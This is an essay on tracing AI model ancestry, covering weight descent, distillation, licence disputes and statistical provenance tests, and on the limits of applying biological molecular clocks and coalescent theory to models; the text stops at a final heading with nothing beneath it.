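# Tracing a model's ancestry from changes in its weights and outputs, and the limits of a molecular clock for models

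## What does it mean for one model to descend from another?

Model provenance is the history of an AI model: which earlier models its makers started from, and what they did to them. Questions about provenance usually arise when a developer sees a rival's product behave much like its own model, and wonders whether the rival built the product from that model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour) or trained it on that model's outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a typical case. Company A spends millions of dollars training a language model and releases it under a restrictive licence. Startup B downloads the model, trains it a little more, and claims to have built its own from scratch. Company A has no access to B's records, so it has to work out the history from B's model, or perhaps only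 from the answers it gives over the internet.

Biologists use shared mutations to infer that species have a common ancestor. They estimate when two lineages split using a molecular clock, which assumes that mutations accumulate at a known rate. Training also changes a model bit by bit, so the same reasoning might show that someone copied a model and when they did.

### How developers build models out of other models

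A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). It calculates these probabilities with a long chain of multiplications and additions, using numbers called weights. Large models have billions of weights.

At the start the weights are random numbers, the random initialization. Training then changes them in small steps. In one training step, a program runs the model on a batch of text, works out which way to push each weight so that the tokens that really came next become more probable, and pushes all the weights at once. In its simplest form the step is

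$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \, g_t$$

where $w_t$ is the list of all the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient (the direction in which the model's error grows fastest) and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. Practical training programs also rescale the gradient, but the learning rate plays the same part in them. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. When a company releases a model's weights, it releases a checkpoint, usually the last one.

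Most developers start from an existing checkpoint rather than from random weights. Fine-tuning means running further training steps on that checkpoint, usually only a few and on narrower data, but sometimes many. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) cites Llemma, a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. Training a LoRA adapter is a kind of fine-tuning that takes fewer computing resources. The developer freezes an original weight matrix $W$, trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and runs the model with $W + BA$.

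Other methods involve little or no training. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Pruning removes layers or smaller units and keeps the weights of the rest. Meta pruned Llama 3.1-8B to get the starting point for its small Llama 3.2 models. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, for example by averaging them.

In all of these cases, weights pass from the old model into the new one, and the relation between the two is weight descent. In distillation, a developer instead trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, and none of the teacher's weights reach the student. The student is often a fine-tune of a third model, in which case it has a weight ancestor as well as a teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a legitimate and common way for a lab to make smaller, cheaper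 versions of its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* uses the term adversarial distillation for systematic, unauthorized distillation by an outsider.

People who have defined descent disagree about whether a distilled student descends from its teacher. Cisco's "Model Provenance Constitution" counts distillation as indirect descent. Zhu and colleagues treat a student and its teacher as independent if their random initial weights were independent. Cisco's choice fits poorly with its own principle that provenance means a causal history of *weights*, but a company worried about licences and inherited vulnerabilities would understandably want to include distillation. The evidence for weight descent is so different from the evidence for distillation that it's safer to keep the two separate, and to say "weight descent" when that is what a test has found.

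Cisco's list of things that do not count as descent is less contentious. Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA have the same architecture and tokenizer (the tool that splits text into tokens), but they are unrelated because OpenLLaMA's makers trained it from scratch. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B are also unrelated in this sense, even though they share a name and a maker, because Meta trained each from its own random initial weights.

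### How much reuse there is

Most public reuse of models happens on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download a model and upload a changed version. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, gathered the records of 1.86 million models there and linked models to the parents their uploaders named. The site had grown to 3,265,679 models by 23 November 2026, according to Ritch (2026) in *Spanner*.

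The links form family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had eighteen direct children, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen had children of their own, but the whole tree contained 147 models over five generations. Some other lineages run to nearly 40 generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of model downloads to models with two or more rounds of derivation behind them.

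Laufer and colleagues use terms from genetics to describe these links. Their traits are the licence, languages and task listed in a model's metadata, the short structured description that Hugging Face stores with it. A child inherits a trait if its entry matches the parent's, and the trait has mutated if it doesn't. Licences mutated in 14.98% of 320,065 parent-child links, and tasks in 23%. Languages can mutate in part. If a parent lists A, B and C and its child lists B, C and D, they share two of the four languages, so the mutation is one half.

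Laufer and colleagues found that siblings, meaning two fine-tunes of the same parent, are more alike than parent and child. This is surprising because, if mutations were random, two sets of changes would separate siblings and only one would separate a child from its parent. They attribute the result to mutations mostly running in the same directions, towards English, permissive licences and shorter, machine-written documentation, so that siblings drift away from the parent together. Biologists would call this convergence, similarity that does not come from a common ancestor. Anyone who counted the differences between two such siblings to estimate how long ago they split would get too short a time.

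However, these mutations are changes to labels. An uploader can change the licence entry without touching the weights, or train a model for months without updating the metadata, so the 14.98% cannot serve as the rate of a clock for weights. The trees also contain only the parents that uploaders chose to declare, which leaves out the case of Startup B.

Declared parents can be doubtful too. Ritch checked 101 of them against the models' weights, using a measure of the angle between two models that is near zero for copies and near a right angle for unrelated models. Two of the 101 models were at nearly a right angle to their listed parent. This doesn't prove that either label is false, because heavy pruning can also produce a large angle, and one of the two models, judging by its name, is half the size of its listed parent. In a few other cases, the weights resembled the listed parent but were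 much closer to some other model. Ritch does not call any of the listings wrong.

### Four questions inside one accusation

"They copied our model" runs together several questions that need different evidence:

1. Are the two models related at all?
2. Which came first?
3. When did they split?
4. Did the copier have permission?

Most existing tests only detect whether two models are related. A positive result for models A and B could mean that B descends from A, that A descends from B, or that both are fine-tunes of an undisclosed third model. The distance between A and B can't settle the direction, because it is the same measured from either model. Release dates are also weak evidence, since companies may hold a finished model for months before publishing it.

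The branching date matters because it can separate theft from ordinary use. Suppose Company A trains a model from January to April and publishes the final weights in June. If Company B's model branches off from an unpublished February checkpoint, B had weights that nobody outside A should have had, which suggests a theft or a leak. If B's model branches off from the final weights, B may have downloaded them after they were published, and the dispute is about whether B kept to the licence.

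This reasoning has a gap, though, because the final weights sat unchanged on A's servers from April to June. A copy stolen in May is therefore identical to one downloaded in July. To tell the two apart from the weights alone, an investigator would have to know how long B had been training its copy since taking it, which is what a clock would be meant to measure.

Whether one model descends from another is a separate question from whether its developer had permission. In March 2026, the coding company Cursor launched a model named Composer 2, and users spotted references in it to Kimi, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Cursor then confirmed it had started from Kimi K2.5, which it had not mentioned at launch, and said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing. But Moonshot's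 statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, describes the arrangement as an authorized commercial partnership. A perfect ancestry test would have come back positive even though there was no unauthorized copying.

A model can count as a derivative under a licence even if it has none of the original model's weights. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* extend the term "Model Derivatives" to models trained on Gemma's outputs to make them perform similarly to Gemma. It is unclear whether copyright law would support such a claim. In *Stealing the mind of a machine*, Karim (2026) asks whether distillation can be theft if nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. The answer matters beyond Gemma because US agencies have accused six China-based firms of distilling American models on a large scale, as eSecurity Planet reported in *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*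 (2026).

### What an investigator can see

What an investigator can learn about a model's descent depends on their level of access. With access to the weights (white-box access), they can compare the two models layer by layer, and may find that only some layers have a common origin. This comparison provides the most direct evidence of weight descent, but it is not much help with distillation, which Ritch's measure, for example, cannot detect.

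Gray-box access is one level down. The investigator can't see the weights but can see the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) points out that many commercial services return these probabilities along with the text. If the service will score any text it is given, the investigator can measure how probable a particular sentence is under the suspect model, for instance one from the supposed parent's training data.

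With black-box access, an investigator can choose the prompts but sees only the text of the answers. A simple approach is to send the same prompts to both models and count how often the first token of the answer matches. Nikolić and colleagues do this with random prompts and avoid ones like "To be or not to", which nearly any model would continue in the same way. An investigator can also estimate the hidden probabilities from the frequencies of the answers to a repeated prompt, but this takes a great many queries.

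An investigator has the least information in what *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls the observational setting. Here Alice, who trained a model, suspects that Bob is running a social media account with it, and she has only the account's old posts. She can't choose the prompts and doesn't know what they were. But she may have good records of her own training run, such as the order of the training examples, and these can partly make up for what she can't see on Bob's side.

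Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it to get its probabilities and text, so each level of access includes the ones below it. The evidence also becomes more ambiguous at lower levels of access. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes black-box methods as less reliable than white-box ones, because a model's outputs vary more than its weights do. More queries would average out random variation, but an investigator who measures only overall similarity still couldn't tell whether one model descends from the other, one imitated the other, or both learned from similar data. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its real derivative. However, a student may resemble its teacher only in behaviour, so an investigator looking for distillation would need the outputs even if they had the weights.

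### The null hypothesis

Any two competent language models agree on a lot, so similarity alone is weak evidence that they are related. Investigators therefore assume by default that the two models were trained independently, which is the null hypothesis. They then calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing evidence at least this strong if the models were unrelated. A very small p-value is a reason to reject independence.

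The meaning of "independent" depends on the test. Zhu and colleagues treat only the initialization as random, so they count two models as independent if their starting weights were drawn separately, even if both learned from the same data or one is a student of the other. Kuditipudi and colleagues test whether Bob's model or text is independent of Alice's whole training run, including the random order of her data. A student that Bob trained on the outputs of Alice's model depends on that run, so a student can be independent of its teacher under the first definition but not the second.

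Nikolić and colleagues, who work only with text, test the looser claim that B's answers match A's more often than they match those of several control models. They acknowledge that this test could reject the null without any descent if A and B learned from similar data and the controls didn't.

A large p-value does not show that two models are unrelated. B may have trained its copy for so long that the test no longer detects the resemblance, or may have disguised it on purpose. Small p-values can also mislead when an auditor runs many tests. An auditor who checks one suspect model against 1,000 unrelated candidates should expect about ten p-values below 0.01 by chance, so a search through Hugging Face for possible parents needs a much stricter threshold than a test against one named candidate. Cisco labels unclear pairs as unrelated, reasoning that a false match leads directly to an accusation,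 while other checks may still catch a missed match.

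## How does a molecular clock date a common ancestor?

A DNA sequence is a string written in four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. Cells copy it with occasional errors, called mutations, and pass these on to their descendants. When one species splits into two, both start with the same string and then collect their own mutations. A molecular clock turns the number of differences between the two strings into a date for the split.

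Biologists first tried the molecular clock on proteins, chains of amino acids whose order is specified by DNA. According to *The Evolution of Molecular Clocks* (Soares and Rito, 2026), Emile Zuckerkandl and Linus Pauling proposed in the early 1960s that the number of amino acid differences between two species' versions of a protein could show how long ago the species diverged. In a 1965 paper on haemoglobin and its relative myoglobin, they found a seemingly constant rate of change in most regions of the chains that had no particular function. They concluded that "there may thus exist a molecular evolutionary clock" (quoted in Dietrich and Aronson, 2004, *Molecular Evolution Activities*).

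Ernst Mayr and George Gaylord Simpson, who studied the evolution of whole organisms, thought evolution was far too complicated and too dependent on historical accident for proteins to change at a steady rate. Their doubt was reasonable, because the bodies of some species change quickly while those of others barely change at all, and it isn't obvious why their proteins should change more steadily.

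### Why neutral mutations keep time

The geneticist Motoo Kimura argued that most of the changes in DNA make no difference to the organism. In *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level* (1968), he calculated that mammals had replaced DNA letters so fast that many of the mutations must have been neutral, meaning neither helpful nor harmful. Natural selection has no effect on a neutral mutation, so chance determines whether it spreads or dies out.

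This luck turns out to be very regular in the long run. Take a population of $N$ individuals with one copy of a gene each, and let $u$ be the probability that a copy picks up a neutral mutation in one generation. The population then produces $Nu$ new mutations per generation. Most of them disappear because their carriers happen to leave no descendants. Occasionally one spreads until every individual has it, and biologists call this a substitution. If we wait long enough, the whole population will have inherited the gene from just one of today's $N$ copies. No copy has an advantage, so each has a chance of $1/N$ of being that one. The number of substitutions per generation is therefore

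$$K = Nu \times \frac{1}{N} = u$$

The population size cancels because a larger population produces more mutations, each with a proportionally smaller chance of taking over. *The Molecular Clock of Neutral Evolution Can Be Accelerated or Slowed* gives this derivation, and Kimura gives the version for species like ours, which have $2N$ copies of each gene, so each new mutation has a $1/(2N)$ chance of taking over.

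So neutral substitutions should accumulate at the mutation rate, whatever happens to the species' population size or environment. In *The Rate of Molecular Evolution Considered from the Standpoint of Population Genetics* (1969), Kimura inferred that the genes of "living fossils", species whose bodies have hardly changed, should have undergone as many substitutions as the same genes in species whose bodies have changed faster.

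The cancellation fails under selection, because a harmful mutation has less than a $1/N$ chance of taking over and a helpful one has more. Biologists who want a good clock therefore look for DNA changes that have little effect, such as synonymous mutations, which change a gene's letters but not its protein.

Even a perfectly neutral clock is somewhat irregular. If substitutions arrive independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A branch on which we expect 100 substitutions will typically have between 90 and 110, an error of about 10% in its length. Manrubia and Cuesta (2018), in *Evolution on neutral networks accelerates the ticking rate of the molecular clock*, note that real clocks are more irregular than this, with a variance greater than the mean in almost every case biologists have analysed. One possible reason, based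 on their model, is that some sequences tolerate many more mutations than others. A population that drifts among neutral sequences tends to end up at the tolerant ones, so neutral mutations accumulate faster over time.

### From differences to years

Suppose each lineage accumulates $\mu$ substitutions per site per year, where a site is one position in the sequence. Two lineages that split $T$ years ago have each been changing for $T$ years, so the expected number of substitutions per site between them is

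$$d = 2\mu T, \qquad \text{or} \qquad T = \frac{d}{2\mu}$$

Forgetting the 2 would make the split look twice as old.

Biologists can't observe $d$ directly, so they line up the two sequences and measure the proportion $p$ of sites at which they differ. This is smaller than $d$ because one site can change more than once. If an A becomes a G and then a T, the two substitutions look like one, and if the G changes back to an A instead, neither is visible. Both lineages may also change to the same letter independently, which is a small case of convergence.

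The simplest correction, by Thomas Jukes and Charles Cantor, assumes that each letter is equally likely to change into any of the other three. As $d$ grows, changes at matching sites (a proportion $1-p$ of the total) make them differ. A change at a site that already differs has a one in three chance of making it match again. This gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}p}{\mathrm{d}d} = (1-p) - \frac{p}{3} = 1 - \frac{4p}{3}$$

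and, since $p$ starts at zero when $d$ is zero, the solution is

$$d = -\frac{3}{4}\ln\left(1 - \frac{4p}{3}\right)$$

If 10% of sites differ, $d$ is about 0.107. At 0.001 changes per site per year, a plausible rate for a fast-evolving virus, the split happened $0.107 / 0.002 \approx 54$ years ago. Without the correction, the estimate would be 50 years, so the correction hardly matters for recent splits.

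Correcting for repeated changes at the same site matters a great deal for old splits, but eventually it stops helping. Two random sequences written in a four-letter alphabet still match at about a quarter of their sites, so $p$, the proportion of sites that differ, levels off at 0.75 however long the lineages keep changing. This is called saturation. Near that limit, very small changes in $p$ correspond to very large changes in time. The table uses the same rate of 0.001 and shows the random error to expect from a sequence of 1,000 sites.

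| Proportion of sites that differ ($p$) | Corrected distance ($d$) | Years since the split | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.107 | 54 | ± 5 years |
| 0.70 | 2.03 | 1,015 | ± 110 years |
| 0.74 | 3.24 | 1,620 | ± 520 years |

Going from 70 to 74 differing sites in a hundred adds about 600 years. In the last row, the random error in $p$ is about 0.014, so a slightly unlucky sample would have $p = 0.754$, for which the formula requires the logarithm of a negative number. We therefore couldn't tell whether the sequences were 1,600 years apart or a million.

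More elaborate corrections give each kind of change its own rate, but they can't restore information that later changes have erased. Biologists can delay saturation by using sites that change slowly, but these sites show few differences after a recent split. *Beyond fossil calibrations* describes the dilemma for synonymous sites, which largely escape selection but saturate quickly.

The number of differences can also be a misleading measure of elapsed time well before saturation. Netti and Weigt (2026), in *Reconstructability of evolutionary intermediates in generative epistatic landscapes*, simulated protein evolution using a model that had learned which combinations of amino acids work together. Proteins that tolerated few mutations took much longer to reach a given number of differences than proteins that tolerated many, so the same number of differences could correspond to quite different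 lengths of time. Estimates of the elapsed time improved when Netti and Weigt accounted for how well the first and last sequences tolerated mutations.

### Where the rate comes from

All of these dates depend on knowing the rate $\mu$, but comparing sequences gives only the product of rate and time. *Model Selection and the Molecular Clock* points out that a small distance between two sequences is equally consistent with a recent common ancestor and with an older ancestor and slower change. In *Bayesian Divergence-Time Estimation*, Heath (2019) gives the example of a branch of length 0.5, which could result from a rate of 0.625 over 0.8 units of time, a rate of 0.5 over one unit, or a rate of 5 over a tenth of a unit.

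More data, such as a longer sequence, would measure the 0.5 more precisely but would still fit all of those combinations. *The Impact of the Rate Prior on Bayesian Estimation of Divergence Times* gives an example using the split between humans and chimpanzees, which fossils place between 5.7 and 10 million years ago. With 300 genes, the analysis gave 3.3 million years when it started from an assumed rate ten times too high, and 26.4 million when it started from one ten times too low. The uncertainty ranges were narrow (2.9 to 3.6 and 24.7 to 28.2 million years), and the wrong assumption had more influence as the number of genes grew.

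To separate rate from time, biologists need a calibration, which is a date from a source other than the sequences. Heath's slides give an example with three species, A, B and C. B and C have each changed by 10% since their common ancestor, and all three have changed by 20% since the root of the tree. If a fossil shows that the ancestor of B and C lived 200 million years ago, the rate is 10% per 200 million years, so the root must be 400 million years old.

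Fossils are imperfect calibrations because the oldest known fossil of a group only gives its minimum age. Soares and Rito don't think this is always serious. If the oldest fossil is 50 million years old and the group arose 55 million years ago, the error is about 10%, which is small next to the other uncertainties. A subtler problem is that an ancestral population already contains several versions of a gene, so two gene copies can have a common ancestor older than the species split. The coalescent, a probability model of how lineages merge going back in time, accounts for this.

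Where fossils are lacking, biologists sometimes use a geological or climatic event to calibrate the clock. The rise of the Isthmus of Panama, for instance, separated the marine animals of the Caribbean from those of the Pacific. But the event may have had nothing to do with the split. Soares and Rito discuss two branches of the European family tree of mitochondrial DNA, a small ring of DNA that people inherit from their mothers. Researchers traditionally thought that the two branches had expanded when the ice retreated after the last Ice Age, and some used that date as a calibration. The resulting clock could not then be evidence that the branches expanded at that time, because the calibration assumed it. Ancient DNA has since made it more likely that the main expansion came with the first farmers, thousands of years later.

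For fast-changing organisms such as viruses, the recorded collection dates of the samples can calibrate the clock. The usual first step is root-to-tip regression. The biologist builds a tree without assuming a clock, measures the distance from the root to each sample, and fits a line to these distances plotted against the collection dates. If samples from 2000, 2010 and 2020 lie 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 changes per site from the root, the line's slope gives a rate of 0.001 changes per site per year. The line reaches zero distance in 1980, which is the estimated date of the root.

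The method needs samples that span enough time for measurable change. Points that fall close to a line don't formally prove that there is a clock. One stricter check is to shuffle the dates among the samples many times and estimate the rate again after each shuffle. If the rate from the real dates isn't clearly different from the shuffled rates, the data contain too little information about time to date a common ancestor.

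Even with good collection dates, different genes can give different dates for the same origin. *Evolutionary Analysis of Inter-Farm Transmission Dynamics* dated the origin of an H7N7 bird flu epidemic from three of the virus's genes. One gene gave mid-January 2003, another late December 2002 and the third late October, with wide uncertainty for the last two.

### When lineages change at different speeds

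The calculations so far used a strict clock, meaning one rate of change for the whole tree. Biologists can test this assumption without knowing any dates by using the relative rate test. They compare two lineages, A and B, with an outgroup, a more distant relative that branched off before A and B split. A and B have had the same time to change since they split, so under a strict clock they should be about equally far from the outgroup.

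Tajima's version of the test counts the sites where only A differs from the other two sequences, $m_A$, and the sites where only B does, $m_B$. It then compares them with

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(m_A - m_B)^2}{m_A + m_B}$$

If A has 40 such sites and B has 20, $\chi^2$ is about 6.7, and a difference that large would occur only about 1% of the time if the rates were equal. If A and B sped up or slowed down together, they would still pass the test, but a date calculated from the old rate would be wrong.

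For a whole tree, biologists more often use a likelihood-ratio test. They fit the tree once with a single rate and once with every branch length free, then check whether the second fit is better by more than its extra parameters would produce by chance. According to Soares and Rito, human mitochondrial DNA usually passes, although L2, a branch common in Africa, makes the strict clock fail. Passing only means that the data are compatible with a constant rate. A very large dataset can fail because of deviations too small to matter.

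After a failed test, a local clock may still make dating possible. It has a constant rate within each part of the tree, but different parts can have different rates. The user normally has to choose the parts in advance. Drummond and Suchard (2010), in *Bayesian random local clocks, or one rate to rule them all*, instead let a program average over the possible combinations of places where the rate might change. A tree of ten species has $2^{18}$, or 262,144, such combinations.

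A relaxed clock goes further and gives every branch its own rate. It assumes that these rates come from a common distribution, so most branches can't be far faster or slower than the rest. In some versions, a branch's rate also tends to resemble that of its parent branch. Without any constraint on the rates, dating would be impossible, because each branch would again supply only the product of rate and time.

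Drummond, Ho and colleagues (2006), in *Relaxed Phylogenetics and Dating with Confidence*, applied a relaxed clock to five genes from 17 marsupials and seven other mammals. The fastest branch had changed 2.7 times as fast as the slowest. One branch could therefore have lasted 2.7 times as long as another with the same number of substitutions, but a strict clock would assign both the same duration.

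Drummond and colleagues also tested strict and relaxed clocks on simulated sequences whose true rates they knew. When the rates varied between branches, the strict clock's 95% range contained the true rate only 3% to 11% of the time. The relaxed clock's range contained it 93% to 100% of the time if the rates varied roughly as that clock assumed. When each branch's rate depended on its parent's in a way the relaxed clock did not allow for, the figure fell as low as 36% for some branches.

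Relaxed clocks are probably the best general tool available, but Soares and Rito warn that their flexibility can let sequencing errors or misplaced species pass for real differences in rate. In a set of simulations where rates of evolution varied, *Investigating the reliability of molecular estimates of evolutionary time* found average errors of 12% to 20% in the dates from one common relaxed-clock method, and much larger errors from two others.

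### Rates that look faster over short periods

Biologists can also calibrate the clock without fossils or guesses about geology, by comparing parents with their children to measure the mutation rate directly. But rates measured over short periods are often far higher than rates measured over long ones.

Ho, Phillips and colleagues (2005), in *Time Dependency of Molecular Rate Estimates*, collected rate estimates for the mitochondrial DNA of birds and primates and plotted them against the age of the date behind each calibration. Rates with calibrations from the last one or two million years were much higher than the rest. The pattern fitted a falling curve,

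$$r(t) = a\,e^{-bt} + c$$

where $t$ is the age of the calibration in millions of years. For a fast-changing stretch of primate mitochondrial DNA, they estimated $a = 0.4535$, $b = 6.408$ and $c = 0.0148$. This means that the apparent rate starts at about 47% per million years and sinks to about 1.5%, with the excess halving roughly every 108,000 years.

To date a split with such a curve, Ho and colleagues added up the changing rate over the whole period until the total matched the observed difference. For the split between modern humans and Neanderthals, the lowest rate in their data gave a date of 2.6 million years ago, the highest gave 145,000, and the curve gave 354,000, all from the same sequences. I would not rely on the 354,000 figure, because Ho and colleagues had few data points for the steep part of the curve and caution that its parameters are uncertain there. But the other two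 dates show that the choice of rate can change the estimate by a factor of 18.

Ho and colleagues' preferred explanation is purifying selection, the gradual removal of harmful mutations. A slightly harmful mutation can survive for many generations before it disappears, so a comparison of close relatives includes mutations that will never become substitutions. Data from apes fit this explanation, since the ratio of protein-altering to synonymous changes was higher within species (0.15) than between them (0.035). Ho and colleagues ruled out sequencing errors as the only cause and thought saturation was an unlikely one.

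Others doubt that selection alone explains why measured rates fall over longer periods. *Counterbalancing the time-dependent effect on the human mitochondrial DNA molecular clock* argues that harmful mutations could last long enough to cause this only in unrealistically large populations. *Prolonged decay of molecular rate estimates for metazoan mitochondrial DNA* found that the decline continues past ten million years in some genes, which suggests several causes. The effect also doesn't appear everywhere. For human nuclear DNA, Soares and Rito give a rate from family studies of 4 to 8 changes per ten billion sites per year, close to the long-term primate figure of about 10. Whatever the cause, it is safest to take the rate from a period about as long as the one being dated.

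### The influenza virus that stopped evolving

A clock based on mutations only runs while the organism is reproducing. The best-known example of a clock failing for this reason began in May 1977, when an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in China and soon afterwards in Russia. Human H1N1 had been absent for nearly 20 years, since another strain displaced it in the 1957 pandemic. The new virus was genetically very similar to a sample from 1950, without the changes expected from two more decades of evolution.

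Some scientists first suggested that the H1N1 influenza virus that reappeared in 1977 had lain dormant or evolved slowly in animals. Scientists now generally assume that it came from a laboratory freezer, though nobody has identified the laboratory. Wertheim (2010), in *The Re-Emergence of H1N1 Influenza Virus in 1977*, used root-to-tip regression to estimate how long it had been frozen. For each of the genome's eight segments, he plotted the returned virus and its descendants separately from other human influenza viruses. The returned lineage was again accumulating mutations steadily, but its samples lacked about 27 years' worth of the mutations expected from their collection dates. A virus collected in 2007 had roughly as many mutations as would be expected in one from 1980.

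Taking the collection dates at face value would also produce wrong dates elsewhere in the tree. An earlier study did this and dated the common ancestor of the returned viruses to 1974 or 1975. After shifting those viruses' collection dates by 27 years, Wertheim estimated that they had begun to diversify about one year before anyone detected them. The shift also cut the uncertainty in the ancestor's date by 39%.

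One mislabelled sample distorted the estimates even more. It was labelled as being from 1954 but was a vaccine strain that combined segments from 1934 and 1977. Such recombination gives different parts of a genome different ancestors. For one segment, including this sample split the estimated date of the returned lineage into two peaks, one around 1950 and the other in the mid-1970s.

Wertheim could find the 27-year gap in the virus's evolution because he had many dated relatives that had kept evolving. With only the 1950 and 1977 sequences, he could not have distinguished a virus frozen for decades from one that had been evolving very slowly. A copied checkpoint also stays unchanged while it is stored on disk.

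## What does the coalescent add, and does it apply to models?

A molecular clock dates the common ancestor of two gene copies, which can be much older than the separation of the populations that carry them. Biologists estimate the gap between the two dates with the coalescent, which describes how long lineages take to merge when traced back in time.

### Tracing gene copies backwards

The simplest starting point is the Wright-Fisher model, an idealized population of constant size $N$. In the haploid version, each individual carries one copy of the gene. Each generation replaces the last, and every new individual inherits its gene from a random member of the previous generation. A version of the gene can therefore become common or disappear by chance, which biologists call genetic drift.

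In 1982 and 1983, three scientists independently worked out how this process looks backward in time (Pritchard, 2023, *An Owner’s Guide to the Human Genome*). The result is usually called Kingman's coalescent, after John Kingman, one of the three. Two individuals alive today have a $1/N$ chance of having inherited the gene from the same parent, in which case their lineages merge in that parent. If they didn't, the chance of merging one generation earlier is again $1/N$, and so on. The chance that the lineages are still separate after $t$ generations is $(1 - 1/N)^t$, and on average they merge after $N$ generations.

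With $k$ lineages there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs that could merge. In a large population, mergers therefore happen at a rate of $k(k-1)/(2N)$ per generation, and the average wait for the next one is $2N/(k(k-1))$ generations. Adding up the waits from $n$ samples down to the last two lineages gives the expected age of the common ancestor:

$$\sum_{k=2}^{n} \frac{2N}{k(k-1)} = 2N\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

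The sum is this simple because $\frac{1}{k(k-1)} = \frac{1}{k-1} - \frac{1}{k}$, so nearly all the terms cancel.

Suppose we sample 10 individuals from a population of 1,000. Ten lineages make 45 pairs, so the first merger takes about 22 generations on average. The whole sample's most recent common ancestor lived an average of 1,800 generations back, and the last two lineages take 1,000 of those generations to merge. Sampling 100 individuals would raise the total only to 1,980.

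Individual pairs vary widely around these averages by chance. About one pair in twenty merges within 51 generations, and another one in twenty takes more than 3,000. Sampling more individuals hardly helps because all the copies of a gene belong to a single genealogy, as Nordborg (2007) emphasizes in *Coalescent Theory*. A sample of ten already has a 9 in 11 chance of including the deepest split in the whole population. Sampling many genes from different parts of the genome is more useful, since sexual reproduction shuffles them and gives them different genealogies.

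Nordborg points out that sequences alone give times only in units of $N$ generations, so the coalescent also doesn't remove the need for a calibration.

### Why genes split before populations

Suppose a population divided in two 5,000 generations ago, and we trace one gene copy back from each side. The two lineages can't meet during the last 5,000 generations because they are in separate populations. Once both are in the ancestral population, they take another $N$ generations on average to reach a common ancestor. If $N$ was 1,000, the gene copies split about 6,000 generations ago, and even a perfect clock would date that split rather than the division of the population.

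The extra wait is the same however long ago the populations separated, so it matters most for recent splits. If the populations had separated only 500 generations ago, the gene date would be 1,500 generations, three times too old. The wait can be very long in real species. Pritchard estimates that two human copies of a typical stretch of DNA shared a common ancestor about a million years ago, before anatomically modern humans existed.

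*Bayesian Divergence-Time Estimation with Genome-Wide Single-Nucleotide Polymorphism Data of Sea Catfishes (Ariidae)* measured the resulting error in simulations. The simplest method joins all the DNA together and dates it as if every site had the same history. For splits about 3 million years old, it gave average dates of 3.3, 3.7 and 5.9 million years with simulated populations of 25,000, 100,000 and 400,000. The multispecies coalescent, which estimates the population split and the ancestral population size together, gave 3.0 to 3.2 million years for all three. It can separate split time from population size because the time since the split is the same for every gene, while the extra wait varies from gene to gene, and varies more in larger populations.

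The same work reanalysed four species of army ant that live in both Central and South America. Earlier researchers had dated the splits between the two regions' populations to more than 3 million years ago. They took this as evidence of temporary land bridges before the Isthmus of Panama finally closed, about 2.8 million years ago. The multispecies coalescent put all four splits between 0.3 and 2.5 million years ago, so the ants could have walked across after the closure. The new dates weaken the case for early land bridges but don't rule them out, because the uncertainty ranges for two of the species reach past 3 million years.

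Confusing the two kinds of split also distorts the clock's rate. Capellão, Costa-Paiva and Schrago (2018), in *Appropriate Assignment of Fossil Calibration Information Minimizes the Difference*, compared human and chimpanzee genomes. Each lineage had accumulated 0.00625 changes per site since the gene copies split, on average, but only 0.00473 since the populations separated. About a quarter of the genetic difference between the species therefore arose before the populations separated.

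A fossil can only date the separation of the species. If a biologist divides the whole 0.00625 by a fossil age of 7 million years, the rate is 8.9 changes per ten billion sites per year. The correct figure for that fossil age is 6.8, near the top of the 3 to 7 range that Capellão and colleagues cite from earlier work based on family studies. They conclude that this mistake explains part of the disagreement between long-term rates and family studies, although their comparison depends on how long a generation lasted in the common ancestor. A rate that is too high makes other splits look too recent, so the same mistake can push dates in either direction.

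### Incomplete lineage sorting

Ancestral variation can also give a gene a different family tree from the species that carry it. Suppose that gorillas branch off first, and humans and chimpanzees separate $T$ generations later. Going back in time, the human and chimpanzee gene copies have $T$ generations to merge before they reach the population that also includes the gorilla's ancestors. If they don't merge by then, there are three lineages in one population, and any pair is equally likely to merge first. Two of the three possible pairs give the wrong species tree. The chance of a mismatch in a haploid population is therefore

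$$\frac{2}{3}\, e^{-T/N}$$

This is about 25% if $T$ equals $N$, and it approaches two thirds if the splits come in very quick succession.

Biologists call this incomplete lineage sorting. In the standard example, given in *How reticulated are species?*, about 15% of human genes are closer to the gorilla's version than to the chimpanzee's, and in another 15% the gorilla and chimpanzee versions are closest to each other. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) used more complete genomes and inferred incomplete lineage sorting in an average of 39.5% of the genome outside the sex chromosomes. An ape family tree built from one gene would therefore have a good chance of being wrong, even with perfect data.

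### A copied checkpoint is a single ancestor

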